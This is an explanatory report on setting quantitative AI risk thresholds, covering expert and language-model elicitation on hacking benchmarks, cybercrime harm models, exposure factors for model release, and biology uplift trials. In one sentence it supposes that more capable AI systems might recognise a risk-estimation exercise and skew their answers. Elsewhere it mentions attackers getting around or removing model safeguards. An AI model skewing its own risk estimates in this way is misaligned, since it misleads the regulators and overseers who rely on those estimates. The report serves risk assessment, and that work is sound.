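The result in the example depends mostly on the judgment that a score of 60 percent means a chance of 0.5. Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) asked real experts to make this kind of judgment in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*. They used Cybench, a benchmark of 40 hacking puzzles that can be ranked by how long the fastest human team took to solve each one. The scenario was a criminal group's attack on a large American company, and the experts considered only the stage in which the group creates and installs malicious software. Professional forecasters in another study had put the chance of completing this stage without help from a language model at 25 percent.

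The study followed the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate). Each expert first makes an estimate alone. The experts then compare and discuss their answers, each gives a revised estimate, and the organisers combine the revised estimates. The discussion is meant to clear up misunderstandings and share evidence, and the experts don't have to agree.

The experts considered five puzzles that had taken the fastest human teams between 7 minutes and five and a half hours to solve. For each one, they estimated the criminals' chance of success if that puzzle were the hardest their language model could solve. They had 15 minutes per puzzle, including discussion.

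Murray and colleagues invited 20 people, of whom 11 accepted and seven answered every question. They excluded two of the seven, who had misunderstood the question. The estimates for the harder puzzles therefore come from five people, three in one discussion group and two in the other.

The experts put the chance at 25 percent without a model and 30 to 35 percent with help from the models of the time, such as OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1. For a model that could solve the hardest puzzles, they estimated 40 to 65 percent. Averages like these don't show how much the two groups disagreed. For the hardest puzzle, the final estimates were 70, 70 and 75 percent in one group, while both people in the other group said 38 percent. The average of the five is about 58 percent, 12 points from the nearest estimate.

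The two groups disagreed about what the puzzles measure. The group with the higher estimates reasoned that many criminal groups have limited skills, so a model that can solve hard technical problems would help them a lot. The other group thought that writing malicious software for a real attack is messier than solving a self-contained puzzle, and that few criminals know how to use a language model well. If the regulator's limit allowed this stage to reach 50 percent, the higher estimates would put the cutoff just below a puzzle that took the best human team four hours. On the lower estimates, a model could solve all five puzzles without reaching the limit. Averaging the estimates would give the regulator a cutoff without settling which group is right about the puzzles.

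The discussion helped one expert, who lowered an estimate for the easiest puzzle from 75 percent to 30 percent after hearing from the others. But it may also have pushed the groups apart. After several rounds, one expert in the group with the lower estimates wrote that, judging from the discussion, a puzzle's resemblance to a real network deserved more attention and its difficulty less. With only two small groups, there is no way to tell how much of the gap came from the people and how much from their conversations.

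Participants also reported some pressure to raise their estimates with every puzzle, because the puzzles came in order of difficulty. They made different assumptions about how good the company's defences were, how much time the criminals had, and whether the language model could solve a puzzle every time or only once. SaferAI's later method addresses some of these problems by defining what counts as solving a task, giving experts much more time, and bringing in skilled forecasters to question their reasoning. But Murray and colleagues do not think more puzzles of the same kind would close the gap between the groups, and they recommend tests closer to real attacks, especially uplift trials.

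The estimates also assume that the criminals have full use of the model, either because they have its weights or have got around its safeguards. If a developer offers a model only to vetted customers, the regulator would have to multiply the estimates by the chance that criminals get access to the model.

### Language models as experts

Few people know both AI and cybersecurity well, and fewer can spend a month on each scenario, so SaferAI also tried asking a language model for the estimates. It gave the model five fictional professional profiles, such as a specialist who stages mock attacks on large companies. Under each profile, the model analysed the benchmark task and then estimated the attackers' chance of success. SaferAI averaged the five estimates. In its instructions, SaferAI told the model that it had been overconfident in the past.

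SaferAI's checks show that the estimates were at least consistent. They rose with the difficulty of the benchmark task, and moved in the right direction when SaferAI made the attackers more capable or the defences stronger. When SaferAI used two hacking benchmarks to represent the abilities of the same AI model, the estimates of uplift were within 3.6 percentage points of each other. The simulated experts also closely matched one of two groups of human experts in the trend of their estimates and in their reasons. That match means little if the human groups disagree as much as they did over Cybench. On a complete risk model, the simulated experts gave much lower estimates than the human experts of how useful an AI model able to solve all of Cybench would be to criminals, because the benchmark contains only puzzles.

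These checks do not show that the numbers are accurate, since there are no real-world outcomes to compare them with. The five profiles are instructions to the same language model, so agreement between them is much weaker evidence than agreement between five people. In their workshop paper, Jackson and colleagues cite research in which language models' estimates differed between models and were biased towards well-documented subjects. They also point out that the method is circular, because the simulated experts are the same sort of system as the one whose danger they are estimating. As AI systems become more capable, they might recognise the exercise and skew their answers. Jackson and colleagues suggest combining simulated estimates with human oversight, partly because policymakers are likely to trust human experts more.

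A sensible approach might be to have language models quickly estimate dozens of factors, use those rough estimates to find the two or three that most affect the total, and have human experts focus on those.

### Bayesian networks

In the Berkeley proposal, *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) object that companies treat thresholds as yes-or-no points, so that a model slightly below the line counts as safe and one slightly above it as risky. The line is also hard to locate because the definitions use words such as "meaningful" and "significant". Jackson and colleagues would rather track how likely it is that a model has made the risk intolerable, and update that probability as new evidence arrives.

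A Bayesian network is a diagram of uncertain facts, called nodes, joined by arrows that show which facts influence which. Each node has a table that gives its probability for every combination of the facts that point to it. In the extortion example, the regulator could add a node for whether the new AI model gives expert-level help in finding files. Suppose the criminals' chance of finding the files is 0.7 with that help and 0.2 without it, and that before any testing the regulator thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the model gives such help. The overall chance of finding the files is then 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.3, and the AI model adds $5 million a year in expected harm.

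Now a team of testers tries to steal files from a practice network with the model's help, and succeeds. Suppose this would happen 80 percent of the time with an expert-level model and 20 percent of the time with a weaker one. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the model is expert-level rises to:

(0.2 × 0.8) ÷ (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2) = 0.5

The chance of finding the files rises to 0.45 and the added harm to $12.5 million, which is still under the limit. If a second, independent test also succeeded, the probability would rise to 0.8 and the added harm to $20 million. The regulator would know after the first test that the added harm was close to the limit, whereas with a single cutoff she might have learned of the problem only when the model crossed it.

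The network can also combine opinions with data. Jackson and colleagues suggest treating an expert's estimate as if it came from a certain number of past observations, with a higher number for a more confident expert. For example, an estimate of 30 percent that counts as 10 observations is treated as three successes in 10 attempts. If the regulator then learns that 12 of 20 real attempts succeeded, the combined figure is 15 out of 30, or 50 percent. If the expert had been very sure and the estimate had counted as 100 observations, the combined figure would be only 35 percent. An overconfident expert can therefore keep the estimate wrong even when there is a lot of evidence against it.

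Networks also become unwieldy as nodes depend on more variables. A node that depends on three others, each with three possible states, needs probabilities for 27 combinations, and a node that depends on six needs probabilities for 729. An ordinary Bayesian network cannot represent loops, such as attackers and defenders repeatedly reacting to each other. Jackson and colleagues illustrate the approach with phishing (deceptive messages that trick people into giving up passwords or money) and do not propose a definitive threshold.

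Like the Berkeley proposal, SaferAI's uses a Bayesian network to combine its factors, but a simple one that leaves out most of the connections between them. It mainly estimates the yearly harm from a specific attack, which the regulator can compare directly with a limit. The Berkeley network focuses more on how the causes, including the defences, affect one another, and on revising the estimate between major studies. The regulator could reasonably use SaferAI's method to set a cutoff and a fuller network to decide when to move it.

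The experts at the workshop largely agreed that the field will need several risk models. Climate scientists already combine forecasts from many models, and if AI risk models built on different assumptions produced similar estimates, there would be more reason to believe them. Two models can also produce different estimates of total harm but show that the same safeguard would reduce it most. That would help someone choosing safeguards, but it would not help the regulator much, because her cutoff depends on the total.

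### Choosing the limit

Koessler and colleagues describe the decisions behind a limit such as the $15 million in the example, starting with which risks it covers. If the limit applies to all AI-assisted cybercrime, the regulator must estimate her extortion scenario's share of the total. If the scenario makes up about a tenth, a $15 million limit on it corresponds to $150 million overall. At the workshop, experts warned that many current methods probably give close to a lower bound on total risk, because the chosen scenarios cover only part of what could happen. A lower bound can be enough to decide which defences to strengthen, but a claim that a model is safe needs an upper bound.

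She then has to weigh harms against benefits. If the same AI model saved companies $200 million a year by finding security flaws before criminals did, an extra $15 million of theft might seem worth accepting, although the companies that benefit may not be the ones that criminals rob. She also has to decide how much the cost of safeguards should count. If a cheap filter on the model's answers would prevent most of the harm, it would be hard to justify allowing it merely because it was under the limit. Some regulators therefore also require that a risk be "as low as reasonably practicable".

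The remaining trade-off is how to handle uncertainty in the experts' estimates. If the limit applies to their best guess, a cutoff of 60 percent satisfies it. If it applies to their highest estimate, the cutoff has to drop to 40 percent. Either reading is valid, but a regulator who did not specify one in advance would probably end up arguing about it with a company whose model scored 50 percent.

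A limit on total harm also doesn't account for who suffers it. Koessler and colleagues note that American oil and gas facilities must meet stricter limits for places such as schools, hospitals and prisons. An AI regulator could set a lower limit for attacks on hospitals than for attacks on banks. Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate bodies to make these decisions because they concern other people's safety. They point to public consultation, which American nuclear regulators used in the 1980s, as one way to give the public a say.

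## What came out when the method was applied to cyberattacks?

Two groups have applied the method to cyberattacks. SaferAI started with individual types of attack and estimated how AI changes each stage. Anterola and colleagues started with an estimate of the global cost of all cybercrime, then estimated how much a leading AI model would add to it. Cybercrime should be the easiest test of these methods, because attacks happen every day and leave at least some record of how often they succeed and what they cost.

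### Nine kinds of attack

SaferAI and its collaborators modelled nine attacks in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. In the simplest, an amateur uses phishing emails to redirect a company's invoice payments. Others include ransomware attacks, in which criminals steal a company's files and lock the originals to extort money, and an attempt by a state's best hackers to steal weapons designs.

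SaferAI asked 43 cybersecurity experts to estimate the effect of AI, and nine agreed to take part. Each scenario required 50 estimates per person in each of two rounds, so the human panel covered only one, a ransomware attack on a small company. SaferAI's simulated experts, in this case the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5, gave estimates for all nine scenarios.

The ransomware model starts from a world in which criminals get no real help from AI. SaferAI estimated that ten gangs of the relevant kind each attack 200 small companies a year, and that an attack has a 6.4 percent chance of getting through every technical stage. A successful attack costs the victim about $815,000 on average. Recovery makes up $650,000 of this and the average ransom the other $165,000, since only about three victims in ten pay. With the cost rounded to $0.8 million, expected harm is:

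10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million = $102 million per year

SaferAI checked this against the criminals' likely income. Each gang would collect about $2.1 million a year in ransoms. If all the roughly 3,000 people in the trade earned at the same rate, ransoms worldwide would come to about $600 million. That is not far from the $813 million that Chainalysis, which traces cryptocurrency payments, reported for 2024. But ransoms make up only a fifth of the estimated harm. The recovery costs come from company surveys, and in the survey that SaferAI relied on most, the average recovery cost across companies of all sizes fell by almost half between 2024 and 2025.

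The table gives the simulated experts' most likely values with AI. One column is for the best models of October 2025, and the other is for a model that can solve every task in Cybench and BountyBench, the two benchmarks SaferAI used. The table leaves out the stages that SaferAI skipped because AI could hardly change them.

| Factor | Without AI | Best AI of October 2025 | AI that solves both benchmarks |
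|---|---|---|---|
| Getting into the network | 60% | 66% | 77% |
| Running malicious code | 50% | 61% | 60% |
| Gaining higher privileges | 70% | 76% | 82% |
| Spreading to other machines | 65% | 70% | 71% |
| Locking the files | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Number of gangs | 10 | 12 | 18 |
| Attacks per gang per year | 200 | 215 | 250 |

No single change is large, but their effects multiply. With the best AI of October 2025, attacks are about 1.6 times as likely to succeed as before and about 1.3 times as frequent, so expected harm roughly doubles even if each successful attack does the same damage. With AI that solves both benchmarks, expected harm rises four- to fivefold.

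This rough multiplication hides a lot of uncertainty. When SaferAI simulated the whole model with the estimates for October 2025, the middle 90 percent of the results ran from about $9 million to $1.7 billion a year. SaferAI found an increase with AI when it compared averages, even though the most likely total, $103 million, was almost the same as the baseline. The baseline is a simple product of most likely values, whereas the simulated results have a long upper tail that pulls their average far above the most likely value.

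In some cases, the human experts' estimates of the increase in total harm were more than ten times the simulated ones. The simulated estimates of probabilities were within 6 percent of the human ones on average, but those of quantities, such as the number of gangs and the cost of an attack, were often lower, by up to 70 percent. Multiplying the factors to estimate total harm compounds these gaps.

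The human experts also disagreed about quantities. Some thought AI would not bring in many new gangs because the main barrier is not technical. Newcomers usually have to join an established ransomware operation, and one of these, LockBit, demanded a deposit of one bitcoin. Others expected newcomers to bypass the established groups by using old ransomware code that anyone can download. The experts also disagreed about whether gangs would want to attack much more often, since this might attract the police. A benchmark of hacking tasks cannot settle either question. The exercise may also have been too demanding. One expert gave a figure for AI-assisted attackers that was a third of the baseline, apparently without noticing, and another gave the same answer for every task, however hard.

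Modelled expected harm was higher with the AI of October 2025 in seven of the nine scenarios. The largest rise was in phishing by amateurs, where the simulated experts pointed out that existing models could already research victims and write personal emails. Expected harm fell in the espionage scenario and for ransomware against large companies. The simulated experts argued that AI tools of the time might mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. SaferAI also found that the language model often replaced the wide, lopsided ranges of the baseline estimates with narrow, symmetrical ones, which lowered the average. This probably caused at least part of the fall.

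The benchmarks are also only weakly linked to some stages of an attack. SaferAI used Cybench for the stage in which criminals negotiate a ransom, reasoning that its cryptography puzzles give some indication of how well an AI could lock files. SaferAI acknowledges that neither benchmark suits this stage. In the comments on *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, an online post about the project, a team member accepts that relying on two benchmarks is probably the main limitation, and adds that some experts thought the tasks they saw had little to do with the stage they were estimating.

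SaferAI also had to improvise to fit a real model's results into the risk model, which takes as input the hardest task an AI can do. The best system on BountyBench, a set of real software flaws, had found five of them. SaferAI had ranked 47 flaws from easiest to hardest, and these five were numbers 3, 5, 29, 35 and 41, which add up to 113. It then added up the ranks starting from the easiest flaw and stopped at number 14, because including the next one would have taken the total past 113. It therefore treated the system as able to find the 14 easiest flaws and none of the harder ones. Another reasonable rule could have led to a different estimate of harm.

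SaferAI advises against basing decisions on its exact numbers. It thinks comparisons, such as which stage of an attack gains most from AI, are more reliable, but the regulator's cutoff depends on the total estimated harm.

### A worldwide total

Anterola and colleagues start from the total yearly cost of cybercrime, so they don't have to cover every kind of attack separately. Their baseline is a 2026 estimate by Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti of about $500 billion, with a 90 percent confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. The three compared 27 earlier estimates and combined a British survey of businesses, an American survey of individuals, and figures for global spending on cybersecurity. Their total includes the cost of defences but not stolen intellectual property or damaged reputations. Anterola and colleagues treat the $16.6 billion in losses reported to the FBI in 2024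 as a lower bound.

The evidence on what models can do comes from a 32-step simulated network built by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. An AI agent starts from a fixed entry point and has to take over the whole network. Most results in the table are for a budget of 100 million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes.

| Model | Release | Average steps completed | Full completions |
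|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | August 2024 | 1.7 (10 million tokens) | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 11 | 0 of 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 16 | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | February 2026 | about 11 | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 22 | 2 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 22 | 6 of 10 |

The last two counts are uncertain. An earlier evaluation of Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, had found three completions in ten, and published counts for GPT-5.5 are either two or three. With so few attempts, luck could explain differences of this size. The results are also out of date, because OpenAI has since placed Astra at its Critical level for cyberattacks, and Astra would presumably complete the network more often than GPT-5.5 did. In SaferAI's 2025 analysis, the best model solved 55 percent of the Cybench tasks it attempted, but by July 2026 Anterola and colleagues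 had rejected Cybench as saturated, at about 93 percent. The column for AI that solves both benchmarks is therefore no longer hypothetical for Cybench.

Anterola and colleagues divided the $500 billion baseline across ten kinds of attack and five tiers of attacker, from unskilled criminals to state agencies. They then estimated how much a model as capable as Mythos Preview would increase the number of attacks and, for the three lower tiers, the chance that an attack succeeds. They held the harm per successful attack constant. On these assumptions, such a model would add $67.9 billion a year in harm if the public could use it, about 14 percent of the baseline.

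| Attackers | Typical attacks | Added harm per year |
|---|---|---|
| Two least skilled tiers | Phishing, business email fraud, off-the-shelf malicious software | $49.65 billion |
| Three more skilled tiers | Break-ins by professional gangs, attacks by state agencies | $18.25 billion |

The researchers say that nearly all the inputs are their own guesses, apart from the baseline and the results on the simulated network. They chose the numbers of attempts, chances of success and costs for the ten kinds of attack to make the harms add up to $500 billion. Low-skill crime therefore dominates the total partly because they assigned it so much of the baseline. For professional gangs, they took the chance of success from the simulated network, though they are cautious about what it shows. They have not yet simulated the uncertainty as SaferAI did, so the $67.9 billion is a single figure without a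 range.

The total added harm is proportional to the baseline, so it would be about $14 billion a year at the low end of the baseline's range and about $136 billion at the high end. Anterola and colleagues base their strong claims on the one finding that holds at both ends, that public access to such a model would add more than $1 billion a year in harm.

### Why it matters who can use the model

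The same model does different amounts of harm depending on who can get access to it, which a test score doesn't measure. If a developer keeps the model inside the company, a criminal has to steal it or bribe an employee. If the developer sells the public access through its own servers, he can open an account and try to get around the safeguards. If it publishes the weights, he can copy the model, remove the safeguards and build it into his own tools.

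Anterola and colleagues therefore multiply the added harm by an exposure factor, which compares each kind of release with public access:

added harm = exposure factor × added harm under public access

The factor is 1 for public access and lower for vetted or internal access, and it can be higher for downloadable weights. Keeping the added harm below $1 billion a year would require a factor of at most 1 ÷ 67.9, or about 1.5 percent. A limit of $500 million would require at most about 0.74 percent.

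The 1.5 percent is a share of the harm, which may be very different from the share of users. Suppose a developer admits only 1,000 security firms, but criminals who steal those firms' accounts or pose as their employees still do 5 percent of the harm they would have done with public access. The added harm is then $3.4 billion a year, well over the limit. To find the real factor, an auditor would need to know how often identity checks admit the wrong people, how often users get around the safeguards, and how well the developer protects the weights. Many of these figures may not be public. Anterola and colleagues guess the factor for each kind of release and cite no source.

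With those guesses, they conclude that the most capable models of June 2026 are too dangerous for ordinary public access, even with strong safeguards, and that only internal use is clearly within the limit. The estimated harm from vetted access is below $1 billion with the central baseline, but it is close to the limit, and may exceed it, when the baseline is near $1 trillion. The required exposure falls from about 7 percent with the lowest baseline to 0.7 percent with the highest.

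SaferAI's assumption that attackers have full use of the model is a reasonable worst case, since people still regularly get around the safeguards on leading systems. But it means that improving a model's safeguards would not change SaferAI's estimate.

### Defenders and the billion-dollar limit

The $67.9 billion is a gross figure because Anterola and colleagues set the benefit of AI to defenders at zero, although the same model can help companies find and fix their security flaws. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) tells developers to weigh these benefits when they assess cyber risks.

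Anterola and colleagues tested how much the omission matters. They expect AI to help defenders most against phishing and common malicious software, which account for most of the added harm. If defensive AI cancelled half the harm from the two least skilled tiers, the total would fall to $43.1 billion. If it cancelled all the harm from those tiers, $18.25 billion would remain, still far above $1 billion.

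This test is less reassuring than it sounds because it counts only reductions in the harm that AI adds. Defensive AI could also prevent some of the $500 billion of cybercrime that happens anyway, and a cut of about 14 percent would offset the full $67.9 billion. Nobody has shown that defensive AI would achieve this, and attackers may well adopt new tools faster than the companies they attack, as SaferAI assumes. But nobody has yet estimated the defensive benefits either, and the claim that public access does more harm than good depends on that estimate.

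Another difficulty is that the $1 billion limit, taken from California's SB 53, applies to a single incident, while the $67.9 billion is a yearly total made up mostly of small crimes. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge the mismatch and use the $1 billion figure only as a rough reference for scale.

A $1 billion limit on total yearly harm is very strict. It is 0.2 percent of the estimated cost of cybercrime, and since that cost could be anywhere from $100 billion to $1 trillion, nobody could tell from the records whether AI had pushed harm over the limit. Yet the same limit could be too lax to protect against disasters. If a model created a 1 percent chance each year of an attack costing $50 billion, the expected harm would be $500 million a year, which is within the limit, even though the California law is meant to prevent attacks of that size.

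To apply the statutory figure, a regulator would have to estimate the chance of one very large incident. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, an expert survey by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), does this for worms, which are malicious programs that spread by themselves. The respondents' median estimate of the chance of at least one worm attack costing $10 billion or more in 2026 roughly tripled when they assumed that an AI capability for making worms was widely available. The median expected damage rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars a year. The sample was small, and the respondents disagreed about which release policies and safeguards would reduce the risk most.

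### A cutoff at the first success

Anterola and colleagues propose that a model should trigger extra safeguards as soon as its rate of full completions on the 32-step network is distinguishable from zero, with a budget of 100 million tokens and a fixed test setup. This is the lowest of several cutoffs they have in mind. They do not derive it from their estimates of harm, though those estimates help to explain why a rate above zero matters. They write that the cutoff would stand even if the estimates changed, because no model released before 2026 had ever completed the network.

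An auditor can check such a cutoff without first agreeing on the cost of cybercrime, and a company will find it harder to dispute "more than none" than a figure such as 5 percent. The proposed cutoff would also have covered two similar models, GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview, that their developers' policies treated differently. In April 2026 OpenAI classified GPT-5.5 as High for cyberattacks and introduced matching safeguards. Mythos Preview did better on the simulated network but triggered no cyber safeguards under Anthropic's policy, which had no cyber threshold.

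A regulator would still struggle to justify a threshold by the harm it prevents. Most of the $67.9 billion comes from phishing and other low-skill crime, where the ability to take over a corporate network hardly matters. SaferAI's simulated experts estimated that the models of October 2025 already gave phishing its largest boost, yet Claude Opus 4.5, released a month later, failed all 15 attempts to take over the network. A threshold based on full takeovers would therefore have missed models that were already adding to the most common kind of harm.

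The researchers' own figures allow a rough attempt at a cutoff based on harm. Suppose, for simplicity, that the $18.25 billion from more skilled attackers rises in proportion to the completion rate. Mythos Preview's rate was 60 percent, so the added harm from these attackers would reach $1 billion at:

60% × 1 ÷ 18.25 = about 3.3%

If a developer cut exposure by 90 percent by vetting its users, the limit would not apply until the completion rate reached about 33 percent. A cutoff based on harm would therefore depend on how the company releases the model, while the proposed cutoff is the same for every kind of release.

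The proposed rule would often miss a model at the stricter of these cutoffs. A model with a true completion rate of 3 percent has only about a 26 percent chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts, and the regulator would need about 100 attempts to have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one success. Even a model with a true rate of 20 percent would fail all ten attempts about one time in nine.

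Anterola and colleagues recognise that a cutoff of one completion could depend on luck. To prevent this, they require the lower end of a confidence interval for the completion rate to be above zero, using an exact method known as Clopper–Pearson. The lower end is the smallest true rate, p, at which a result at least as good as the observed one would still occur 2.5 percent of the time. For one success in ten attempts, it satisfies:

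1 − (1 − p)^10 = 0.025, so p = 1 − 0.975^(1/10) = about 0.0025

That is a quarter of one percent, which is above zero. One success in 1,000 attempts gives about 0.000025, also above zero. The lower end is zero only when every attempt fails, however many attempts the testers make, so the requirement adds nothing to the simpler rule that one success is enough. A single success does prove that a model can sometimes complete the network, provided the test recorded it correctly. But whether a weak model gets that one success in ten attempts is still largely a matter of luck.

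To make a difference, a requirement would have to set the lower end of the confidence interval above some positive number. If that number were 5 percent, a model would need three successes in ten attempts, which give a lower end of about 6.7 percent, because two successes give only 2.5 percent. Whether GPT-5.5 passed would then depend on which published count is right. The regulator would also have to justify choosing 5 percent, which is the argument Anterola and colleagues hoped to avoid.

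The token budget also affects the result. Raising it from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59 percent, with no sign of levelling off. A model that fails at 100 million tokens may succeed with more, and a well-funded criminal group or a state could afford more. Anterola and colleagues fix the budget so that results are comparable, but the 100 million figure is a convention that doesn't follow from their estimate of harm.

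Anterola and colleagues expect the main disputes to move to the higher cutoffs, because AI systems have already found large numbers of real security flaws in open-source software. One automated project reported 203 previously unknown flaws. They want to track the ability to find flaws separately, since a model can be much better at exploiting flaws than at finding them. Their candidate test, CyberGym, has 1,507 tasks based on real flaws, and the best published success rate on the full set was about 20 percent. They do not say what CyberGym score should trigger stricter safeguards.

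## What do uplift trials measure, and what have they found?

In the risk models for cyberattacks, estimates of how much AI helps an attacker came from experts or from a language model imitating them. An uplift trial measures that help experimentally by giving the same tasks to people with and without the AI. Most published trials are about biology, because companies and governments worry that a chatbot could help someone with little training make a biological weapon.

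These trials bear directly on the regulator's 60 percent cutoff. METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, reports that by early 2025 OpenAI's o3 was outscoring 94 percent of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. If these scores mean a model can coach a beginner through real experiments, a laboratory trial should show it. Active Site, a nonprofit, ran such a trial in the summer of 2025, and Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) reported the results in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*.

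### How a trial works

Hong and colleagues recruited 153 people around Boston and randomly assigned 77 to work with AI and 76 to work without it. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, even in ways the researchers don't measure. If people had chosen their own group, those who chose AI might also have been keener or better organised, and the researchers could not have separated these advantages from the effect of the AI.

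The control group could use search engines, YouTube, textbooks and scientific papers, but the organisers blocked chatbots and AI search summaries, and participants could not ask outsiders for help. The AI group had the same resources plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The trial therefore measured how much AI helps beyond internet search, rather than how much the newest models improve on last year's.

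This trial's result applies to people about as skilled as its participants. Most were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. Trained biologists might gain more from the same model because they would notice bad advice, or less because they would need less advice.

Trial organisers have to use a harmless task that resembles the dangerous one, because no ethics board would let volunteers make a weapon. Hong and colleagues set five laboratory tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence, using materials that do not cause disease. Participants received goals but no instructions, and had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to work out how to reach them. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each one came from, so they could not favour either group.

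Organisers also have to decide whether to leave the AI's safeguards on. In this trial the models ran without the classifiers that companies use to catch dangerous requests, so the result estimates how much the models help someone who has got around them. With the classifiers on, the trial would have estimated how much the models help an ordinary customer, and the result could have changed whenever a company adjusted its classifiers.

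Finally, the organisers name one result in advance, the primary endpoint, and use it to judge whether the AI helped. Otherwise they could pick whichever result looked best. If a trial tests five independent tasks and accepts a 5 percent chance of a false alarm on each, the chance of at least one false alarm is:

1 − 0.95^5 = about 23%

The primary endpoint in Boston was the share of people who completed all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus.

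### Where a trial fits in the chain

If AI changes only the chance that an attempt succeeds, the formula for expected harm gives:

added harm = attempts × (chance with AI − chance without AI) × harm per success

A trial can estimate the difference in brackets, or at least the part that depends on skill. The participants worked in a fully equipped laboratory and chose their materials from an inventory, so the result doesn't measure whether an attacker could obtain a laboratory or the materials. They also did the tasks separately, not as one continuous project. A trial with paid volunteers cannot measure how many people want to cause an epidemic, how many of those would try, or how many people would die if one of them succeeded, so the regulator needs other evidence for these factors.

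### The trials of 2024

The best-known early trials tested planning and knowledge instead of practical work. In 2024, Mouton, Lucas and Guest at RAND, an American research institute, had teams plan a biological attack, some with the web alone and some with a language model as well. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which compares earlier trials, lists a randomised exercise of this kind with 15 teams and a p-value of 0.64. If the model had made no difference, chance alone would have produced a gap between the groups at least as large as the observed one about 64 percent of the time.

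OpenAI's trial of the same year had 100 participants and compared GPT-4 with internet access. It found at most a mild, statistically insignificant improvement in the accuracy of people's answers, according to the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026).

These results were weak grounds for reassurance even in 2024. A trial with 15 teams split between conditions could detect only a very large difference. Both trials also measured only what people could write down, although much of the difficulty of making a weapon lies in carrying out the plan.

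### Eight weeks in a laboratory

In the Boston trial, 4 of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 people with only the internet.

| Task | Internet only | Internet and AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 77.6% | 81.8% | 1.05 |
| Growing human cells | 55.3% | 68.8% | 1.25 |
| Assembling DNA | 18.4% | 15.6% | 0.85 |
| Producing a harmless virus | 11.8% | 18.2% | 1.54 |
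| Measuring the amount of RNA | 6.6% | 10.4% | 1.58 |
| **All three core tasks** | **6.6%** | **5.2%** | **0.79** |

The AI group did worse on the primary endpoint, but the numbers are so small that two more successes would have put it ahead. It did better on four of the five individual tasks, though none of these differences was significant. The closest to significance was growing cells, where the AI group also succeeded about six days sooner on average. Among people who attended nearly every session, the difference in growing cells was significant when tested on its own (80 percent against 63 percent), but it was one of many comparisons, so a false positive is quite possible.

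Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues also pooled all five tasks in a statistical model that uses the results on each task to inform the estimates for the others. They estimated that the success rate on a typical task was about 1.4 times as high with AI (95 percent interval 0.74 to 2.62), and that the probability that AI helps at all was about 85 percent. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had succeeded, so it deserves less weight than the endpoint they had named in advance. It does make a dramatic effect unlikely, because the trial would almost certainly have shown it if these models had made novices ten times as successful at a typical task.

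Participants in the AI group sent an average of 23 prompts a day, but the heaviest users were no more likely to succeed at growing cells, and 40 percent of the group never uploaded a photograph of their work. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource. Between the second and eighth weeks, people with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

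### What a null result leaves open

Statistical power is the chance that a trial will detect an effect of a given size if the effect is real. It depends heavily on how many people succeed, as well as on how many take part. Based on pilot work, Hong and colleagues expected about 19 percent of the internet group and 40 percent of the AI group to complete the core tasks. At those rates, 75 people in each group would have given them 90 percent power. But only five people in the internet group succeeded, so at least 13 in the AI group would have had to succeed, a rate about 2.6 times as high, for the difference to be statistically significant.

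They calculate that the trial had about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds (a rise in the completion rate from 6.6 percent to about 12 percent) and a 73 percent chance of detecting a tripling. These figures may be too high, because at a true rate of 12 percent, 77 people would produce 13 or more successes only about one time in seven.

A standard approximation shows how large a trial would have to be. If p₁ is the success rate without AI and p₂ the rate with it, the number of people needed in each group is roughly:

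n = (1.645 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.645 sets the false-positive rate at 5 percent, and the 0.84 sets the power at 80 percent. Detecting a doubling from 6.6 to 13.2 percent requires an n of about 250 per group, more than three times the size of the groups in Boston.

The trial tested whether AI makes a detectable difference, but the regulator needs to know whether the difference is small enough to keep expected harm under her limit. Suppose that limit allows AI to double the chance of completing the core tasks. The 95 percent interval for the ratio of success rates with and without AI runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI cutting success by about three quarters and with AI more than doubling it. To rule out a doubling, she would need a trial in which the upper end of the interval fell below 2. Even if AI made no difference, she would need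 about 460 people in each group for an 80 percent chance of showing that it less than doubled success.

Trials can get more information from the same number of people by measuring intermediate steps, which more people complete. When Hong and colleagues split four of the tasks into 22 steps, the share of people who reached each step was higher in the AI group for all but one. However, someone who completes four of six steps has not made anything dangerous.

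### Larger gains on a computer

Another trial from early 2026 found much larger gains. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices eight sets of biology problems to solve on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. They report that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet.

The 4.16 is a ratio of odds. AI raised average accuracy from about 5 percent to just over 17 percent, which is a ratio of about three and a half. The two kinds of ratio differ more when success is common. In the Boston trial, for example, the gain in growing cells was 1.25 as a ratio of rates and about 1.8 as a ratio of odds.

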